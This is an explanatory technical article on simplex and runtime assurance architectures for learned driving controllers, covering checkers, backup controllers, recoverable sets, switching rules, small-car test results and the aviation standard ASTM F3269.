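# Simplex and runtime assurance architectures for learned driving functions

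## Why a learned driver is paired with a checker

Runtime assurance is a method for using a control system that nobody has proved safe. A second system, simpler and better understood, monitors the first while it runs and overrides it before it can do harm. The method developed over several decades in control theory and aerospace. It now matters for cars because neural networks do much of the driving.

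A learned driver is a neural network, trained on examples of driving, that chooses how a car moves. Older automated cars split this work among modules that find the objects around the car, predict where they will go, plan a path, and turn it into steering and braking. An end-to-end policy combines most of this work in one trained network. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes such a network as learning perception, prediction and planning together and mapping sensor inputs to trajectories, which are paths with times attached. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) argues that this avoids the older design's problem of errors accumulating from module to module. But it concedes that a network going straight from images to actions offers no principled way to inspect its reasoning. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, likewise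 warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end driving.

### What proof and mileage can show

An engineer who wanted to prove a learned driver safe would face two problems. The first is that tools for proving properties of neural networks take too much computation to scale to the networks in modern driving systems, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026). The second is that a proof needs a statement of correct behaviour, and nobody can write down what a truck looks like in terms of pixel values. In practice, labelled examples are used in place of a specification, as Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) observed in their survey *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*. Both problems remain severe with newer models, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026).

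The best-known argument against relying on test driving and crash counts to show that a learned driver is safe comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from a human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times better, or one fatal accident per billion hours. Showing that a car meets this target takes more than a billion hours of driving, or some 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

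Suppose a car causes an average of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. The chance that it causes none in a billion hours is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power 10⁹, or about 37%. (The paper's proof uses a looser bound of about 13.5%, which is enough for its purpose.) A clean record over that time therefore does little to distinguish this car from one that never kills anyone, so testing needs more than a billion hours. The chance of a clean record falls to 5% at about three billion hours. According to Mobileye, changing a single line of the planning software means starting the count again.

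Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that simulation can solve this problem. A simulator may reproduce the accident rate of one driving policy very well. But if engineers change the policy, and once in a hundred million times the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers, nothing guarantees that the simulated humans will be confused in the same way.

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At 30 miles an hour, that is about nine million hours, just under 1% of Mobileye's billion-hour target. It is also nine times the 30 million miles that Mobileye's argument requires for a car that only has to match a human. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 55 fewer crashes, a statistically significant difference. Road testing can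 therefore show that a car is better than people at avoiding the kinds of crash that happen often enough to measure, but it cannot reach the billion-hour target, which Mobileye chose based on the reliability of airbags and aircraft.

The mileage also describes past software on particular roads. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua (2026) that the system changes too often for old miles to provide much definite information about the current one. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active freeway construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Its crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed these problems.

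Runtime assurance avoids part of the difficulty by shifting the burden of proof to a second system. If that system can keep the car safe whatever the network does, engineers have to verify only that system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial based largely on aerospace experience, points out that this verification gets no harder as the network grows and doesn't have to be repeated when the network changes, which answers the complaint about the single line of code. The tutorial also cautions that engineers still need some confidence in the network itself, and that where a simple controller could do the whole job, a designer should use it without runtime assurance.

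### A stopped truck and four roles

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a truck that has stopped in its lane. The network controlling the car, the *learned driver*, has not detected the truck and keeps commanding a constant speed.

A second component, the *checker*, has its own obstacle detection, which picks up the truck. It also has a rough model of the car's braking. At 6 metres per second squared the car needs 75 metres to stop, and a half-second delay before the brakes engage adds another 15, so the car can still stop in time from anywhere beyond 90 metres. The combinations of speed and distance from which braking still works make up the *recoverable set*. To leave a margin, the checker enforces a *safe envelope* slightly inside that set, with its boundary at 100 metres for this speed.

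When the car is 100 metres from the truck and the learned driver is still commanding a steady speed, the *switch* disconnects the learned driver and gives control to the *backup controller*. The backup controller may be very crude, able only to brake hard in a straight line, but here that is enough to stop the car 10 metres short of the truck.

In Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, a conventional lidar (laser-ranging) detector checks for obstacles that the network has missed, and the only override is a full stop.

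Unlike an ordinary fault monitor, a checker has the power to act. Cheng and colleagues list many monitors that only report, for instance that a camera image looks unlike anything in the training data. Such a report may be useful to a checker, but it does not slow the car by itself.

### Switching, filtering and path rejection

Handing over to another controller is the oldest kind of intervention and the easiest to analyse, because one of two known controllers is always in charge. It is also abrupt, since the passengers feel nothing until 100 metres and then full braking. If the car drifts back and forth across the limit, control may switch between the two controllers many times, which engineers call chatter. Many designs therefore latch, meaning that once the backup controller has taken over, it keeps control until some release condition holds, such as a clear road.

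A *safety filter* changes the learned driver's command as little as it can. At every instant it looks for the command closest to the requested one among those that keep the car recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a car heading towards a wall, and their condition carries over to the truck. Call the distance *d*, the speed *v* and the strongest braking *a*. Leaving aside the half-second delay, the quantity 2*ad* − *v*² is positive while the car can still stop and zero when it only just can. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink, and the less of it is left, the more slowly it may go. If the margin may lose at most its own size per second, the highest acceleration that the filter will allow is

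−*a* + (2*ad* − *v*²) / 2*v*.

For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the filter caps acceleration at 5 metres per second squared when the truck is 130 metres away, which is hardly a constraint. The cap falls to zero at 105 metres, so until then the filter does not alter a learned driver's command to hold a steady speed. At 90 metres the filter requires braking at 3 metres per second squared, and at 75 metres it requires the full 6. It intervenes earlier than the switch and builds up gradually. The filter needs more computation, and it also needs a mathematical description of the recoverable set that is good enough to calculate with, which is hard to obtain for anything much more complicated than a car approaching a wall.

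*Path rejection* is possible because many learned drivers output a path for the next several seconds, and a checker can examine the whole path before the car drives any of it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what such methods check: the risk of collision, the space other vehicles could occupy, the road boundary, and whether a fallback would still be available. A five-second path at 30 metres per second is 150 metres long, so the checker could reject a path through the truck well before the car came near the 100-metre limit. This extra distance is the main advantage, but the checker has to predict where other road users will be in five seconds, which is difficult for a cyclist, though trivial for a parked truck.

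*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a layer in Waymo's cars, which verifies the trajectories that the company's generative model produces. When the layer rejects a trajectory, something still has to drive the car. Bansal and colleagues' system sends the violated limits back to the network for a second proposal, and its safety layer imposes its own action only if that proposal also fails. Real systems mix the types fairly freely in this way.

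### The same roles under other names

Different fields arrived at this arrangement separately and named its parts separately. Hobbs and colleagues collect a page of aliases for the method as a whole, among them safety filtering, sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking. The commonest names for the parts are these:

| Role | Control theory | Aviation | Car industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver | advanced, primary or high-performance controller | complex function | doer |
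| Checker | monitor, decision module | safety monitor | checker, guardian, validation layer |
| Backup controller | safety, verified or high-assurance controller | recovery function | fallback |
| Switch | decision logic | switch | arbiter |

Papers use the term "baseline controller" for opposite roles. In some of the work that Hobbs and colleagues list, it means the unverified system that needs monitoring. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), which applies the scheme to a driving model that takes language as well as images, uses the term for the conservative controller that takes over.

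A recovery controller handles the emergency and returns control as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller finishes the trip, though less well than the original controller would have. A reversionary controller is much harder to build for public roads because it has to be a simple system that can drive.

### Missed and needless interventions

A checker can err by allowing a dangerous action, called a *missed intervention*, or by overriding a safe one, called a *needless intervention*. Adjusting a given checker to reduce one type of error usually increases the other.

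The truck scene shows why. Suppose the learned driver has seen the truck this time and means to brake firmly but late, starting at 95 metres and slowing at 5 metres per second squared. It would stop 5 metres short, but the checker, with its limit at 100 metres, overrides it anyway. Moving the limit to 90 metres prevents this needless intervention, because the car now stays within the limit all the way to a standstill. But if the driver has missed the truck and the checker's distance reading is 5 metres too long, the backup controller now takes over at a true distance of 85 metres, and the car hits the truck at about 28 kilometres an hour. The 10-metre margin that caused the needless intervention was there to prevent this kind of collision. Moving the limit only exchanges one kind of error for the other, whereas better sensors would let a designer shrink the margin and have fewer errors of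 both kinds.

Needless interventions can also be frequent, because nearly all driving is safe and so almost every judgement the checker makes could be a false alarm. A checker that judges the situation ten times a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. If one in a million were a false alarm, and the alarms occurred independently, the car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

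How much of each error is tolerable depends on the consequences of an interruption. A lift door that reopens for nobody is a small annoyance, so many false alarms are acceptable in a lift. The designers of Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter jets out of dives before they hit the ground, instead ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They counted an automatic recovery as free of nuisance only if it began in the last second and a half before it would have been too late. They had reason to be this strict. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot indicated a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. False alarms in a car on a busy motorway are closer in seriousness to those in the jet than to those in a lift.

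### Where the views part

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the checker should be. The oldest view, simplex, is that a small verified controller can keep a learned one within safe limits however badly the learned one behaves. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 is based on a version of this idea. The certification effort goes into the mechanism that enforces those limits, and the complex function stays uncertified. Mobileye's engineers want the checker to enforce the car's duties to other road users, so that the car never causes a crash even if it cannot always avoid being in one. A stricter view requires a proof, for every planned path, that the car can follow it without hitting anything. The car industry's safety standards suggest holding the checker to strict requirements and the learned driver to looser ones. Some developers doubt that anything simple can judge traffic,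 so they run two complete driving systems that limit each other. Others think the checker must itself be learned, or that safety has to come from the driver's own training.

They disagree on four questions. The first is whether a checker can see what a large network has missed, which was assumed in the truck scene. The second is whether the checker has a safe action to take. In the truck scene it could brake in a straight line, but a safe action does not always exist, and braking can endanger the car behind. The third is whether the checker is independent of the driver, since it adds little if the same conditions blind both. The fourth is how checkers have performed in ordinary use. The best evidence on this comes from automatic emergency braking, which has been overriding human drivers for years.

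## The view that a small verified controller can bound a learned one: the simplex architecture

The simplex architecture began as a way to replace software in machinery that had to keep running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a semiconductor process that deposits thin films from a plasma. Because new control software might contain bugs that testing had missed, a trusted controller ran alongside it, ready to take over if the new software pushed the process towards its limits. This protection did not depend on how the new software worked, so engineers could later put a neural network in its place.

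Lui Sha, one of the four authors, turned the idea into a general argument about complex software. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questioned many engineers' belief that building the same function in several different ways makes a system robust, and proposed relying on a simple core instead. Foo's slides of the same title list the argument's three postulates: complexity causes bugs; some bugs are harder to remove than others, so each further unit of effort adds less reliability; and budgets are finite, so a second version of a program takes effort away from the first.

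A simple model that fits these postulates sets a program's reliability at *e* raised to the power −*C*/*E*, where *C* is the program's complexity and *E* is the effort put into it. With a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10, one team produces a program that works 90.5% of the time. If three teams split that effort equally and their programs vote, each program works only 74.1% of the time. The majority is right 83.3% of the time, even if the programs fail independently.

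That comparison reverses once the budget is large enough for one team to reach about 96% reliability, and safety-critical software must be far more reliable than that. At such levels, the case against voting depends on whether the programs fail independently, and Foo notes that no method can ensure this. The model's result about simplicity is more robust. A core one tenth as complex as the full program, built with a fifth of the budget, works 95.1% of the time and fails about half as often as the full program built with the whole budget.

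Sha illustrates the architecture with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. They run quicksort and pass the result to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort confirms the order in a single pass. If it didn't, bubble sort sorts the list slowly. The simple program provides the critical property, correct order, while the complex one adds speed, which is desirable but not critical. However, if quicksort has lost an item from the list, bubble sort cannot restore it. A backup controller for a car has the same limitation, so it has to take over while the damage is still reversible.

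For a car, the critical property is not hitting anything, and the desirable ones include arriving on time and driving smoothly. The backup controller needs to secure only the critical one. Zheng and colleagues call this asymmetry fundamental to simplex because it lets the backup be far simpler than the controller it replaces. But the backup need not be as simple as a brake. Foo gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary controller based on that of the older 747.

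### Computing the recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as a set of states in which no safety limit is broken and the system stays within the set if the backup controller takes over.

The classic way to find such a set uses a *Lyapunov function*, a kind of energy that never increases under the backup controller. Suppose a car is drifting away from the centre of its lane, with *e* its distance from the centre in metres and *s* its sideways speed in metres per second. The backup controller steers so that the sideways acceleration is −*e* − 2*s*, which pulls the car towards the centre and damps the drift. The car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, and its steering can produce a sideways acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared.

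Try *V* = *e*² + *s*² as the energy. While the backup controller steers, *V* changes at the rate

2*es* + 2*s*(−*e* − 2*s*) = −4*s*²,

which is never positive. So if *V* is below some value when the backup controller takes over, it stays below that value. On a graph of *e* against *s*, the states with *V* below a given value form a disc, and the largest disc that fits between the lane limits has a radius of 0.8, which means *V* below 0.64. Inside it the backup controller never asks for more than about 1.8 metres per second squared, so the steering limit holds as well. The disc is a recoverable set, and the checker can test for membership with two multiplications and an addition.

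This set leaves out some recoverable states. A car half a metre off centre and drifting outwards at 0.7 metres per second has a *V* of 0.74, so the checker would classify it as unrecoverable. But the backup controller would stop the drift at about 0.67 metres off centre, still inside the lane. A set that is easy to prove safe usually excludes some safe states, which makes the checker intervene when it doesn't need to.

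Real systems have more than two variables, so the disc becomes an ellipsoid in many dimensions, and engineers search for its shape as well as its size. *Verified Switched Control System Design* (2014), a presentation, describes a method for this search and credits it to a 1999 report by Seto and Sha. The method takes the limits and a linear model of the system, *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the state and *u* the command. A solver for linear matrix inequalities, a type of optimisation problem that computers handle well, then returns a backup controller *u* = *Kx* and a matrix *P*. According to the presentation, as long as *x*ᵀ*Px* is below 1, this controller keeps the system within every limit and makes *x*ᵀ*Px* shrink.

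This works only for systems that are linear or nearly so. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) says that no direct method produces a trusted backup controller and switching rule for other systems, and that this has kept simplex from wider use. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) extends the approach to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, using barrier certificates, which are proofs resembling Lyapunov functions. Where nobody has a precise model, as in some chemical plants, Foo says that engineers may have to map the set by experiment.

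### Switching one decision period early

Braking towards a stationary obstacle is a nonlinear problem, but it can be solved by hand. If the backup controller decelerates at a constant rate *b*, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33.3 metres, so any greater distance to the obstacle is recoverable.

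A checker that switched at exactly 33.3 metres would still let the car crash, because it makes its decisions at intervals. Call the interval *T*, and suppose that the learned driver can accelerate at up to *a*. Just after a check, the worst it can do is to accelerate fully until the next one. By then the car has covered *vT* + *aT*²/2 and is travelling at *v* + *aT*, and from that speed it still has to stop. The checker may therefore leave the learned driver in control only if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

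*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

With *a* at 3 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the three terms are 2, 0.015 and 34.3 metres, so the checker must switch at about 36.4 metres. With two checks a second, it must switch at 48.9 metres.

Suppose the designer ignored this, and a check finds the car 33.4 metres from an obstacle, just enough room to stop if it brakes immediately. The learned driver keeps control and accelerates. At the next check, a tenth of a second later, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 21 kilometres an hour. If the next check comes after half a second, the car hits it at about 49 kilometres an hour.

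*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to build this lead time into a switching rule. A designer can shrink the recoverable set by the fastest rate at which the state can approach the set's edge, multiplied by the interval. In the example, the car's margin shrinks by about 30 metres per second. The car approaches the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its growing speed lengthens the stopping distance by another 10 metres per second. An interval of a tenth of a second therefore requires about 3 metres of extra margin.

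Alternatively, the checker can simulate the command the learned driver has proposed. If that command holds a steady speed, the checker can delay switching until 35.3 metres with ten checks a second, or 43.3 metres with two. When the model allows for uncertainty, the checker computes every state the car could reach before the next check and switches if any is unrecoverable.

The safety theorem follows from this rule. Suppose the car starts inside the recoverable set. At each check, the learned driver keeps control only if the car is certain to be inside the set at the next check. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, and it keeps the car inside the set by definition. By induction, the car never leaves the set. The proof doesn't depend on how the neural network behaves, so it holds even if the network outputs random numbers.

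### Returning control, and doing without a verified backup

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup controller in the original scheme keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is impractical for a car, because the first intervention would end the trip. Their Neural Simplex returns control to the network when a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another switch within a set time, or when the car is far enough inside the boundary. Both conditions are stricter than just being back inside the boundary, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

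Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup controller is driving. At each step the network proposes an action, and a simulator predicts the state it would have led to. If that state is unrecoverable, the network receives a large penalty.

Phan and colleagues found that penalising a network's mistakes during training worked much better than correcting them. They trained networks to balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million time steps for each network. In some training runs, the backup controller's action replaced every unrecoverable one, and the network learned from the replacement. In others, the network learned from its own unrecoverable action and a penalty. They then tested each network from the same 1,000 random starting positions. The networks that had learned from replacements chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 trials, after an average of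 about 15 steps. Those that had received penalties never did so in 500 steps. Balancing a pendulum is very different from driving a car, but the result is a reason not to train a learned driver behind a checker that silently corrects its errors, since the training data then contain no record of them.

Verifying the backup controller is harder, especially if it has to do more than brake. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. One requires extensive verification of the backup controller and the switching logic, and the other makes no assumptions about the backup. Black-Box Simplex, designed by Mehmood and colleagues, takes the second approach.

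It always keeps a safe plan in store. In the braking example, the learned driver proposes to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second. A second controller, also unverified, extends the proposal into a complete plan to hold speed for a tenth of a second, brake until the car stops, and stay there. The checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout and the car remains safe indefinitely afterwards, the checker stores it and the car carries out its first step. At 35.2 metres, no plan that begins by holding speed passes any more, so the car carries out the next step of the stored plan, which is to brake.

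The car always follows a plan that the checker has already found safe, so the proof requires only a safe initial plan and a checker that never accepts an unsafe one. If the checker runs out of time, the car keeps following the stored plan. A checker that rejected every plan would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned driver is never overridden if its actions always leave a safe plan available and the second controller and checker find a safe plan whenever one exists. In their simulation of 15 F-16 fighters crossing a circle simultaneously, two aircraft collided under neural network control alone. With the stored plans, all 15 kept 1,500 feet apart.

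Black-Box Simplex reduces the work of verifying the backup controller, but its checker has to predict in real time where each plan leads, using a model accurate enough to trust.

Programmers can also make mistakes when implementing Simplex, since a robot may have many untrusted components that each need their own switching logic. SOTER, a framework that Desai, Ghosh and colleagues published in 2019, generates this logic. For each module, a programmer declares an untrusted controller, a safe controller and a safety condition. If these declarations satisfy certain rules, the framework guarantees that the module meets the condition. The team used SOTER to build a drone surveillance system from several such modules.

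### Tests on simulated and small cars

Simplex-Drive, which Chen, Sun and colleagues presented in 2022, is the closest of these designs to ordinary driving. It supervises a network that learned by trial and error to change lanes in dense simulated traffic. The backup controller excludes every velocity that would lead to a collision if the surrounding cars kept their own velocities. In the simulations, the car stayed safe even when the network's choices would have taken it into danger. Simulation is a favourable test because the checker can read every car's position and speed directly.

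The most detailed measurements come from the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested four learned controllers on it. Twenty times a second, their checker assumes the current command stays fixed for one second and computes boxes that cover everywhere the car could go in that time. If a box touches a wall or a traffic cone, a backup controller steers for the widest gap. The learned controller has to propose safe commands for 1.25 seconds before it regains control.

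In 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute, the car crashed 93 times. More than half of these crashes happened at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second, with controllers that had learned by imitation. The real car had no crashes in 80 runs, but the learned controllers drove it only about 9 to 26% of the time. The backup controller drove the rest of the time, partly because most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide, so a command held for a full second often led to a wall. These runs therefore provide little evidence about supervised learned driving.

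According to Foo, Sha instead expected that the high-performance controller would normally stay well within the backup's limits and that those limits would hardly affect it. That is plausible for an industrial process that stays near a set point, but the F1/10 results suggest that this expectation does not hold for a vehicle that has to pass close to objects.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added moving opponents. They ran three controllers at three speeds, with and without obstacles, five times in each setting. Adding up their results gives the following totals:

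| Supervised controller | Runs with a collision, no simplex | Runs with a collision, simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex cut collisions from 81 to 22 overall but increased them for the gap follower. Musau and colleagues write that this controller also had fewer collisions, but their own figures contradict this. All ten of its crashes with Simplex happened at the lowest speed and with the smaller number of opponents, where it had not crashed without it. A likely reason is that the backup controller limits the car to 0.3 metres per second and stops it near obstacles, which may have put it in the way of opponents travelling at 0.5 metres per second.

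These tests leave out an important part of simplex. The checker determines whether the current command leads to a collision within a second, but not whether the backup controller could still save the car afterwards, and nobody had verified that controller. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture as a whole therefore carries no guarantee, even though the calculation of the boxes does. When they extended the checker's prediction further ahead, the remaining collisions disappeared, but the backup controller drove much more of the time.

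Uncertainty about the car itself similarly reduced the share of time the neural network drove. With an exact model, the network drove about 80% of the time. This fell to 63% when the checker allowed for errors of 20% in the model's parameters, and to 38% when it allowed for errors of 45%. In runs where the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the network's share fell from 77% with an exact model to under 2% at the largest error.

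The checker also has to run on time. The F1/10 checker ran under ordinary Linux and occasionally missed its deadline. For the example car travelling at 20 metres per second, one missed check doubles the interval to 0.2 seconds and raises the distance needed from 36.4 to 39.4 metres. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, deal with this by dividing one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, and the checker, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors run in the other. If the network's software crashes, falls behind or is attacked, the backup controller still has its own processor time and memory.

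Nesti and colleagues tried the design on a rotating pendulum and on a small wheeled rover with a camera and lidar, and report that it handled the networks' unsafe behaviour in both cases. For the pendulum's checker, the team computed a Lyapunov region of the kind described above. They write that it is hard to find equations that cover every unsafe situation in complex cases like the rover's, so there they set limits on speed and on distance to obstacles, which may be sensible but are not backed by the theorem.

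### The theorem's premises on a public road

The guarantee holds if all of these are true:

- The checker has the car's true state, including the distance to everything it could hit.
- The car moves as the model predicts, to within a known error.
- The brakes and steering carry out commands with at least the assumed strength.
- The car is inside the recoverable set to begin with.
- The backup controller keeps the car inside that set from every state in it, and always runs on time.

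The first premise is the hardest to satisfy on public roads. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers receive the full state, and note that reconstructing it from partial observations is prone to error. If neither the learned driver nor the checker detects a stopped truck, the formula gives the same result as it would for a clear road, and the backup controller never takes over. Perception Simplex adds a separate lidar detector in an attempt to fix this problem.

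An early attempt was Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised. It used model cars that sometimes collided because an overhead vision system located them wrongly. A simplex version of that system reported the cars' locations correctly at least 99% of the time. It also gave a confidence level for each location, so that other components could stop a car whose position was in doubt. That was enough for a laboratory, but a car that makes ten checks a second would make 360 errors an hour if 1% of the checks were wrong.

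The second and third premises depend on the weather and on maintenance. If a wet road reduces braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, the car that switches at 36.4 metres needs 50 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 38 kilometres an hour. Designing for the wet road all year round would move the switching point to 53.5 metres and cause needless interventions on every dry day. A damaged brake has the same effect, but without the advance warning that a weather forecast gives. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure changes how the system moves, so a simplex design made for the healthy system may no longer work. They therefore propose a more robust version.

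A car can easily start inside the recoverable set, since a parked car is inside it, but staying there is harder when the obstacles move. If a van pulls out and stops 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car is outside the set, even though neither the learned driver nor the checker made an error. Musau and colleagues call such situations inevitable collision states, and note that ruling them out would require looking infinitely far ahead. The checker has to rely on assumptions about what other drivers will do, and Mobileye's engineers would base those assumptions on the duties that road users owe each other.

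The last premise is easy to meet on a straight road, where the backup controller only has to brake. On a bend it also has to steer, so it has to find the lane. A controller that can do this in rain, at night and through roadworks is no longer small, and verifying it begins to resemble the problem simplex was meant to avoid.

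## The aviation view: certify the bound and not the function, as in ASTM F3269

Aviation has turned the idea behind simplex into a possible route to certification. Regulators normally approve airborne software by examining how engineers built and tested it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for this software, engineers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. To look for unintended behaviour, they run tests derived from the requirements and check which parts of the code the tests never reach.

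In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) explains that engineers cannot rely on this method for a neural network because nothing in its source code traces back to a requirement. One test may run every line of the code, but the network's behaviour depends on weights that were set by training and that no engineer chose.

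ASTM International's standard F3269 allows an applicant to use a function that nobody can certify, provided that components backed by adequate evidence keep the aircraft within safe limits. ASTM calls these components *assured* and the function they supervise the *complex function*.

In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and three colleagues argue for this approach. The five engineers, who included employees of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote while ASTM was voting on the current edition of the standard. They warn against reading the standard as a way to certify complex flight controllers. The applicant instead shows that the operation of the aircraft is safe. They argue that this opens aviation to adaptive algorithms and to commercial products whose source code is unavailable. One of their examples is automotive software, which may have years of service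 but lacks the records that aviation requires.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the idea to Sha's simplex. But F3269 only lists what a designer has to establish, by whatever method the regulator will accept. It contains no theorem and no method for computing a recoverable set.

### What changed between the editions

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), dealt with drones and software whose behaviour is hard to predict. The second, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has a wider scope. A complex function can now be a human, or any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted assurance practices. ASTM writes that it developed the practice with unmanned aircraft in mind, but that the practice "may be applicable" to aspects of manned aircraft.

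Other changes affect the argument itself. In the 2017 edition, the checker monitored only the aircraft's state. It may now also examine the complex function's output before the aircraft acts on it. ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the first also stated that the complex function could not be the only available means of control. The second instead requires working out where the protection applies, which ASTM calls *coverage*.

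The 2021 edition drops two pieces of advice from 2017. One was to keep the recovery function's commands as simple as practicable, and the other was to treat repeated takeovers during a single mission as a possible sign that the complex function was performing improperly. The learned controllers on the real F1/10 car would have looked unfit for the job by the second criterion. The 2021 edition instead advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

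The 2021 edition appears to be the latest. GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, listed no later one in June 2026.

### The components and the data they may trust

A small unmanned cargo aircraft with a learned autopilot might, for example, have to stay out of the airspace over a town. The aircraft's computer stores the boundary of that airspace as a geofence.

Sensor data first reaches the *input manager*. ASTM divides data into assured and unassured, and the checker and the backup controller may use only assured data. The input manager can turn unassured data into assured data by testing it. It discards impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks independent measurements against each other using known models of behaviour. If the barometer shows the aircraft descending while satellite positioning shows it level, at least one measurement is wrong.

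This works well for quantities that always have a value, such as height. It helps less with objects. If no sensor detects a power line, the readings are all consistent with empty air, so they pass.

The autopilot's output is also unassured. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, this output went straight to the checker, and the working group was still debating whether to reroute it. ASTM's published version sends it through the input manager whenever the checker examines it, so that malformed output from a network is less likely to corrupt the checker.

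The checker, or *safety monitor*, uses two limits. The outer limit, the *predefined bounds*, is the geofence, and crossing it means the whole system has failed. The inner limit, the *trigger threshold*, is the edge of the safe envelope, where the backup controller takes over.

The distance between the threshold and the fence depends on how far the aircraft travels towards the fence during a recovery. Suppose the aircraft is flying straight at the fence at 20 metres per second. The sensors, the checker and the switch need half a second to respond, and the aircraft travels 10 metres in that time. The backup controller then banks the aircraft at 45 degrees and turns it away, with a turn radius of about 41 metres. The threshold must therefore be at least 51 metres from the fence.

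A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises this to about 93 metres, because the aircraft approaches faster and the wind carries it towards the fence while it turns. ASTM lets the designer fix the threshold in advance or have the aircraft recompute it in flight, but warns that a threshold recomputed in flight may be imprecise enough to need an extra margin.

If the aircraft crosses the threshold and the turn brings it back, the checker may return control to the autopilot once its behaviour is acceptable again. If the autopilot's commands would still take the aircraft towards the town, the backup controller keeps control for as long as necessary, which ASTM counts as safe operation. Designers should prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth, and must prevent harmful jolts when it switches.

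A system may have several checkers and several backup controllers. For example, the fence checker may recommend a left turn while a terrain checker, having detected a hill there, recommends climbing straight ahead. ASTM requires an *arbitrator* to choose between them so that the switch receives exactly one instruction. It suggests picking the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome, but gives no method for comparing the risks of a hill and a town. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration as a topic for further research.

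### The level rule and the coverage rule

Nagarajan and colleagues require the bounding components to have the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Aviation has five levels, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the input manager, checker, switch and backup controller all need level A.

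The published standard sets the level less directly, through a safety assessment, and ASTM recommends basing it on the hazards that a failure of the complex function would create. This would normally give the same level, but it leaves an applicant some room to argue. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Hook's team held that engineers need not treat the complex function as a complete black box and may claim partial credit for assurance work already done on it.

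The reasoning behind the rule is that once the autopilot misbehaves, only the bounding components can prevent an accident. The rule therefore keeps the same standard of evidence, but it reduces the amount of software that has to meet that standard only if the checker and backup controller are easier to verify than the network. Cofer's presentation lists as a potential problem whether engineers can define such components. In a project on certifying machine learning, the aviation research group AVSI similarly asked under what conditions simplex cannot work.

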